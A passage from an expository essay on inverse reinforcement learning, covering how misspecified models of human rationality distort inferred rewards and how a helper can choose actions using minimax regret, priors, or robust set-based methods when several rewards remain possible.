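The law still holds, but it applies to each conclusion separately. The Boltzmann analyst's program returns a single reward function that doesn't show which assumption each conclusion rests on. He has to work out for himself that the order of the drinks rests on a credible assumption and the sizes of the gaps between their rewards rest on one that isn't credible.

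### How large the error can be

Robustness in this sense is a yes-or-no property. Hong and colleagues ask how far wrong the inferred reward can be when the behavioural model is only slightly wrong. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of

ln (true probability of the action / probability under the assumed model)

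Their first theorem is discouraging. It concerns actions that vary continuously, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, there is a true model that differs from it by as little as one likes, in every state and for every reward, and under which the inferred reward is badly wrong. (The printed theorem puts the squared error above half its largest possible value, which cannot happen if the inferred value is in the middle of its range. The construction in the proof does allow an error of half the range.)

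In their example, an analyst sees a person pick exactly 1 from the numbers between 0 and 1, and infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but she is also oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 1, where her choices are a billion times as dense as the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes her overall behaviour.

Hong and colleagues rightly consider this example contrived. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, she will pick a number in it less than once in a million choices, so the analyst has seen something that almost never happens. The example also depends on having little data, because an analyst who watched for long enough would see all the low numbers.

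Their second theorem is more encouraging. It limits the average squared error in the reward parameters to

(2/c) × the KL divergence between the true and assumed models

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the reward. The argument is easiest to follow with unlimited data:

1. The program picks the parameters whose predictions are closest to the behaviour. The true parameters miss by some divergence D, so the inferred ones miss by at most D.
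2. The theorem assumes "strong log-concavity", which implies that the average log-likelihood falls by at least (c/2)d² at a distance d from its peak.
3. The peak is at the inferred parameters, and the fall from there to the true ones is at most D. So (c/2)d² ≤ D, which gives d² ≤ 2D/c.

Suppose a woman chooses only between tea and coffee, and tea is worth 1 more to her. The Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 predicts that she will pick tea 73% of the time, but she is distracted and picks it 65% of the time. The divergence is 0.016. The analyst infers a reward gap of 0.62 instead of 1, an error of 0.38. If he knows that the gap lies between −3 and 3, then c is 0.045 and the theorem limits the error to 0.84. If the gap could be anywhere from −10 to 10, c falls to about 0.00005 and the limit rises to 26, which is more than the width of the whole range. The guarantee therefore depends on a further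 assumption about how large rewards can be.

Strong log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example where going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They argue that many natural biases still satisfy the condition.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error grows gradually in practice. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of slipping at each step. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing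 pad. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the pad, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning the game. In all these tests, the error in the reward grew with the divergence between the models, and small divergences did not cause large errors.

They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The analyst's model mixed this policy with a nearly optimal player. As the human policy's share of the mixture rose, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

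This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The analyst's model improved because it included more of the right answer, whereas a psychologist who improves a model of human behaviour may remove one error and leave or introduce others. The test was also easier because the reward was a single number and pooling the games removed the differences between the ten players.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward by the ordinary (L2) distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be far apart by this measure and rank all policies alike, or close together and rank them in opposite ways. Suppose one analyst infers that a person values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and another infers 100 units. Their answers are 99 apart, but they agree that she prefers tea. If they instead infer gaps of 0.01 and −0.01, their answers are only 0.02 apart, but they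 disagree about which drink she prefers. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and leave strong log-concavity largely unexamined.

The objection to using the distance between parameters seems to rule out reading the theorem as a general guarantee that better models lead to better decisions. It matters less for the experiments, because the nearer square in the grids is always worth 1, which fixes the scale, and in Lunar Lander the distance between two parameters is a distance between two places on the ground. Hong and colleagues recommend more robust measures for future work. They chose this distance because the reward might later be used in an unknown environment, and in some environments small differences in reward lead to large losses.

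### Biases mistaken for noise

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found worse results from assuming Boltzmann rationality. They simulated people with known biases, because finding out what real people want would itself require assumptions about their biases. Some simulated people were short-sighted, optimistic, pessimistic or averse to losses; others overestimated their control over events or cared only about the best moment of an experience. Most tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions.

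The analyst started with a prior probability for each reward function and updated it after watching up to 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored the result by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the analyst gives to the true reward. An analyst who gives all 64 reward functions the same probability has a log loss of 4.16. They found that when the analyst wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, updating could give a higher log loss than keeping the prior.

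Suppose there are two possible rewards, and a short-sighted woman keeps taking actions that, under the Boltzmann model, are three times as likely given the wrong reward as given the right one. After ten such steps the analyst believes in the wrong reward by odds of 59,049 to 1, and more data of this kind makes him more certain. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, the short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one beyond it, and the analyst infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

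Chan and colleagues' result does not conflict with the theorem that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, because the theorem doesn't cover short-sighted people, who often take the wrong action most of the time. Log loss also heavily penalises an analyst who is confident in a reward with the right optimal policy but the wrong gaps, although a helper could safely use that reward in the same environment. The Boltzmann assumption did fairly well when Shah and colleagues measured how much true reward a plan earned.

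Getting the kind of bias right often mattered more than getting its size right. In many cases, an analyst who knew that the person was short-sighted but was wrong about how far ahead she looked did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also beat the Boltzmann model, whether the analyst assumed a low discount factor for a person who planned only a few steps ahead or the reverse. This suggests assuming a kind of bias but leaving its size open, a weaker assumption that loses little credibility and keeps most of the benefit.

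A bias could even help the analyst if he knew it exactly. Every bias except loss aversion had some setting at which the person revealed more about her reward than a rational person would. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward she had, so the analyst learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the analyst gained half of the available information. Chan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the analyst needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

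### Copying people and learning what they want

Whether a false model does harm also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone and using it to find out what she wants. For imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to be the true one, as long as it leads to the right behaviour. If the model fits, the reward always does this in the environment where the analyst learned it, because he chose a reward that his model turns into the observed policy. Running the model forwards on that reward therefore reproduces the policy.

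A reward inferred from a false behavioural assumption can reproduce people's choices and still misrepresent what they want. The Monty Hall contestants stayed with their first door 87% of the time, although staying lowers the chance of winning the car from 2/3 to 1/3. An analyst who assumes they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 therefore infers that they value a goat 5.7 units more than a car. A program that is Boltzmann-rational with this reward will stay 87% of the time, as they did, but a program that optimises the reward on their behalf will always stay, which maximises their chance of getting a goat.

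Even a program that imitates behaviour may need the true reward if its environment changes. Hong and colleagues note that this is the reason to infer a reward instead of simply copying the behaviour. Suppose the host opens all the doors and lets the contestants take whichever prize they like. The model that imitated them perfectly would now predict that they choose the car about three times in a thousand.

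## Choosing actions when several rewards remain possible

An analyst who makes only credible assumptions about people will often be left with a large set of possible rewards, and a helper still has to choose an action. Cochran's complaint that wide bounds are useless applies here only if the best action differs between rewards in the set. Under the ordering assumption from the drinks example, the analyst can't say how much better tea is than water, but a helper choosing between the two doesn't need to know, because tea is better under every reward in the set.

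In decision theory, one action dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Manski reports that decision theorists agree on avoiding dominated actions. The hard problem is choosing among the actions that remain.

How much of the reward an analyst needs to identify depends on the task. Lazzati and Metelli make this precise with a loss L(r, x), which measures how badly a choice x turns out if r is the true reward. They define the "uninformativeness" of the data for a task as the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee:

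min over choices x of [ max over rewards r in the identified set of L(r, x) ]

This quantity is zero for the choice between tea and water, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm there. It is also zero for a program that only has to get as much reward as a person does in the same environment, since the program can copy her policy without knowing what she wants. It is positive for the choice between coffee and the faulty machine. Skalse and colleagues asked only whether the ambiguity matters for a given purpose. Lazzati and Metelli object that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much it matters, since a program may still do a task almost perfectly when the possible rewards disagree.

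### Three ways to choose

Suppose a man always goes to jazz concerts when his friends go. He may love jazz, or he may go for the company, and both explanations fit everything he has done. A helper can buy him a ticket to a concert he would attend alone or cook him dinner. The ticket gives him a reward of 10 if he loves jazz and 4 if he goes for the company. Dinner gives him a reward of 5 either way.

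| Action | Value if he loves jazz | Value if he goes for company | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ticket | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B: dinner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Regret is the shortfall from the best action available under the same reward. If the man loves jazz, dinner has a regret of 5. If he goes for the company, the ticket has a regret of 1. Three criteria give different advice:

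- Maximin chooses the action with the highest guaranteed value. The helper cooks dinner, which is worth at least 5.
- Minimax regret chooses the action with the smallest largest regret. The helper buys the ticket, which is never more than 1 worse than dinner.
- Expected reward requires a probability p that the man loves jazz. The ticket is then worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p on average, which is more than 5 if p is above one sixth.

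These criteria come from work on uncertainty about the world, such as how patients will respond to a drug. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, points out that they also cover uncertainty about what to maximise, as when a planner wants to satisfy people's preferences but doesn't know them. A helper with several possible rewards is in the same position.

If the helper will face the same choice on many evenings, he can lower his maximum regret by choosing dinner on some and the ticket on others. Manski shows that a planner who minimises maximum regret will divide a population between two treatments when either might be the better one. Here, Manski's formula gives dinner a share of 1/(1 + 5), or one evening in six. The average regret is then 5/6 whether the man loves jazz or not, compared with a worst case of 1 if the helper always buys the ticket. Manski compares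 this to an investor who diversifies. Mixing also gives the helper evidence from the man's reactions to each kind of evening, although interpreting them requires its own behavioural assumption.

### For and against minimax regret

Manski argues for minimax regret because maximum regret measures the loss that can result from not knowing the true reward. A choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whichever reward is true. Maximin gives no such guarantee, and in the example it risks a loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1.

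Another reason to prefer regret to maximin in reward learning is that maximin can depend on differences in reward that choices cannot reveal. Suppose that, if the man goes for the company, he enjoys every evening 2 units more than the analyst thought. In that case, the ticket is worth 6 and dinner 7. His choices could not reveal this, because adding the same amount to every option never changes a choice. But the lowest value of the ticket rises to 6 while that of dinner stays at 5, so maximin now favours the ticket. The regrets are still 1 and 5, and the threshold for p is still one sixth.

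The best-known objection to minimax regret comes from Herman Chernoff, who observed in 1954 that it can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody takes shouldn't change the choice among the others. Suppose the helper could also send the man on a boat trip with his friends, worth 12 if he wants company and 0 if he loves jazz.

| Action | Regret if he loves jazz | Regret if he goes for company | Largest regret |
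|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dinner | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Boat trip | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the boat trip to the list makes the helper switch from the ticket to cooking dinner, even though he doesn't choose the boat trip. Under maximin or expected reward, adding it would not affect how the ticket and dinner compare.

Manski replies that a decision maker wants to do well in the choice she faces, and needn't care whether she would be consistent across hypothetical menus. He adds that the violation never forces her into a dominated action. This seems a good reply for someone with a fixed menu. It is less reassuring for a program whose menu an engineer has written, since adding an action the program never takes could change what it does.

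A more practical objection is that minimax regret ignores how likely each reward is. Even if the chance that the man loves jazz were one in a thousand, the helper would still buy the ticket and lose about 1 unit on almost every evening. Manski recommends the criterion for decision makers who have no credible probabilities, so he would not apply it to someone who knew that figure. But analysts often have a rough idea that some rewards are far-fetched, and under this criterion they can use that idea only by excluding those rewards altogether.

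An analyst who can't say which action is better can still use minimax regret to choose between them. In the choice between coffee and the faulty machine, the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 puts coffee ahead by 0.20. If the model's gaps may be wrong by up to δ, and δ exceeds 0.20, either action could be better. The helper could then lose at most δ − 0.20 by bringing coffee, but up to δ + 0.20 by pressing the button. Minimax regret therefore favours coffee for every value of δ. Manski would call this choice reasonable but not optimal, because the button may be better.

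Under the ordering assumption alone, however, minimax regret does not favour either option. If rewards can be anything from 0 to 10, coffee could be nearly as good as tea or nearly as bad as water, so either option could be almost 5 worse than the other. If the helper can mix them, he can halve the worst average loss by bringing coffee on half of the days and pressing the button on the rest.

### Rewards without a common scale

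These calculations assume that one unit of reward means the same thing whether the man loves jazz or goes for the company. His behaviour doesn't guarantee this, particularly if the two rewards come from different behavioural models. Suppose one analyst inferred that he loves jazz by assuming Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1, and another inferred that he wants company by assuming he acts optimally. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so the second analyst could equally well have reported 40 for the ticket and 50 for dinner.

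| Company reward multiplied by | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected reward favours the ticket if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dinner | Ticket | 1/6 |
| 5 | Ticket | Tie | 1/2 |
| 10 | Ticket | Dinner | 2/3 |

Rescaling one reward reverses the choice under both worst-case criteria and can reverse it under expected reward, even though neither analyst's claims about the man's preferences change. Using the Boltzmann model for both rewards would not solve the problem if β were unknown, because the scale of each reward would then be unknown too.

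If an analyst doesn't choose a scale and keeps every multiple of each reward in the set, both actions have infinite maximum regret. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli note that this happens in general, because the identified sets for the standard behavioural models are unbounded. Worst-case methods avoid infinite regret by considering only rewards in a bounded range, such as −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias comes from choosing that range instead of another bounded set.

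The answer changes with the normalisation. One possible rule gives the best option a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. Each mistake then has a regret of 1, so the options tie under minimax regret, and the helper has discarded any information about how much the man cares in each case.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that limits on people's mistakes have a definite meaning. Applied to the ticket and dinner, their rule gives rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 if the man loves jazz, and 4/9 and 5/9 if he goes for the company. The largest regret is 1/9 for the ticket and 1/3 for dinner, so the helper buys the ticket. But if the analyst subtracts 4 from both rewards in the company case before applying the rule, a change no behaviour could contradict, those rewards become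 0 and 1. The ticket's largest regret then rises to 1, and the helper cooks dinner.

A normalisation is therefore an assumption about how strongly the man feels under one explanation compared with the other. An analyst can support it with evidence if something is worth the same to the man under both. For instance, if £10 means as much to him whether he loves jazz or company, the analyst can express every reward in pounds. The analyst then has to find out what the man would pay under each explanation, and may have to infer that from behaviour too. Without a common measure like this, an arbitrary choice of units may determine what the helper does, even if the analyst has avoided strong assumptions about rationality.

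### A prior over rewards and behavioural models

A Bayesian analyst assigns a prior probability to each pair of a behavioural model f and a reward R, updates these probabilities as data D arrive, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Bayes' rule gives the relative odds of two pairs:

P(f₁, R₁ | D) / P(f₂, R₂ | D) = [P(D | f₁, R₁) / P(D | f₂, R₂)] × [P(f₁, R₁) / P(f₂, R₂)]

If the two pairs predict the same behaviour, the first ratio on the right is 1 for any data, so the odds never change. Suppose the analyst thinks it nine times as likely that Nora, the chess player, wants to win and plays badly as that she wants to lose and is bad at losing. He will still think so after a thousand more games, and if he had started with the opposite odds, he would have kept those too.

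The data can still affect the decision by eliminating other explanations. Suppose the analyst studying the jazz-goer starts with a probability of 0.1 that he loves jazz, 0.4 that he wants company and 0.5 that he decides by tossing a coin. If the man joins his friends every time, the probability of the coin theory soon falls close to zero. Love of jazz rises to about 0.2 and company to about 0.8, which is enough to favour the ticket. The odds between these two are still one to four, and watching him for longer would not change them. If the analyst had started with 0.05 for jazz and 0.45 for company, he would have ended with about 0.1 and 0.9, and would have recommended dinner from the same evidence.

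In Manski's terms, identification removes states from the prior and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. He quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis with an inappropriate prior can "be terrible in a practical sense" even if it satisfies the axioms of rational choice.

Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that, unlike equal weighting, are designed not to favour any of the policies a person might demonstrate. They assume that the analyst knows the behavioural model, which can be optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best on average across the possible reward functions is the one that does best under their average. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the centroid, derive a formula for it and give an efficient way to estimate it from recorded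 behaviour.

Their priors fix the total weight of all the rewards that would explain a given policy. But once the analyst knows the policy, his decision depends on how that weight is spread among those rewards. Being neutral between policies doesn't determine the spread, so the averaging still relies on an assumption that he can't test by observing the person's behaviour.

A Bayesian can reply that the alternatives hide their assumptions. An algorithm that returns one reward from the identified set in effect gives that reward a probability of 1, usually without anyone defending that choice. If the analyst instead writes down a probability of 0.2 for love of jazz, critics can see the number, dispute it and substitute their own. This reply is strong against methods that pick a reward arbitrarily, but weaker against an analyst who reports the whole set and claims no probabilities. A prior is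 also harder to scrutinise when it covers thousands of reward parameters and several behavioural models, because few readers could tell what it implies for a particular decision.

By Manski's law, a range of priors is more credible than a single prior because it assumes less, and a decision maker can still use it. Suppose the analyst will say only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The ticket's expected regret, 1 − p, is then at most 0.9, while dinner's, 5p, can reach 1.5, so minimising the largest expected regret favours the ticket. The analyst could also report just the threshold of one sixth. People who put the probability at 0.3 and at 0.9 can then agree on the ticket while still disagreeing about the man, provided they accept the scale the analyst used to calculate the threshold.

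### Methods that plan against a set

Most existing algorithms return a single reward, but some recent ones work with the whole set. Lazzati and Metelli developed Rob-ReL, which estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards. A demonstration, for example, rules out those under which the demonstrator fell short of the best policy by more than a stated amount. The algorithm then takes three steps:

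1. It finds the largest difference in value between the two policies, M, under any reward that remains.
2. It finds the smallest difference, m, in the same way.
3. It returns the midpoint (M + m)/2 as its estimate and (M − m)/2 as the worst possible error.

The problem is tractable because both policies are fixed, so the difference in their values is linear in the reward. Planning is harder because the comparison is with the best policy, which changes with the reward, and finding the worst case is then computationally hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided some reward satisfies all the feedback by a margin.

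One illustration of the method used a simulated driver, Alice, on a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. Her true rewards for reaching them were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true value was 0.39. The algorithm received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of particular drives. The rewards consistent with this data allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst possible error of 0.82. Picking a reward arbitrarily from the set would have had a worst possible error of 1.64.

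The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which way Alice would rather steer. If a helper had to steer for her, he would go right under minimax regret, because that could lose at most 0.62, while going left could lose 1.02. With two policies, the sign of the interval's midpoint always gives the minimax regret choice. The experiment was a small demonstration. Its feedback was consistent with Alice's true reward by construction, and the algorithm had exact values for the policies and transition probabilities. It also relied on a fixed scale, with every reward between 0 and 1.

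The safest reward to report may be one that doesn't fit the data. The drinks example illustrates this result, which Lazzati and Metelli find counterintuitive. Optimality implies that tea and coffee are equally good, while the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 implies a reward gap of 0.69. An analyst who thinks one of the two models must be true can report a gap of 0.35, which is wrong under both models but by no more than 0.35.

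Other methods try to shrink the set of possible rewards before choosing an action. Kim and colleagues collect behaviour from several imperfect people who share a reward, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of optimal, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Unlike the method of Poiani and colleagues, theirs does not need one person to be exactly optimal. They measure the remaining ambiguity as the largest regret, under any reward in the set, of the policy that is best under the true reward. They prove that this regret is small if some mixture of the observed people's policies comes close to the best policy and their limits are tight. It can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, provided their behaviour varies enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one person's limit.

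Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the first of these guarantees can be made arbitrarily tight, yet two standard methods still infer a reward whose best policy falls well short. One method fits a maximum entropy model with a separate β for each person, and the other ranks the people by performance. They report better results than the comparison methods in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model.

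Someone still has to set the limits, and a limit that is too low will exclude the true reward. They also have to choose a reward from the set, which can still contain one that is the same for every action. Kim and colleagues therefore add further rules to select a useful reward.

For language models trained on people's comparisons, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises the worst-case regret over rewards near the learned one. It proves that if the model can choose its responses to each prompt independently, the worst case can be computed one prompt at a time, which makes the problem much easier.

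This set resembles the tolerance δ around the Boltzmann gaps, and it protects against a false behavioural model only if the true reward lies within the chosen distance. In Kallus's simulation, the wrong noise formula turned a gap of 2 into 0.69, so a set that allowed each gap to be wrong by up to 1 would have excluded the true reward.
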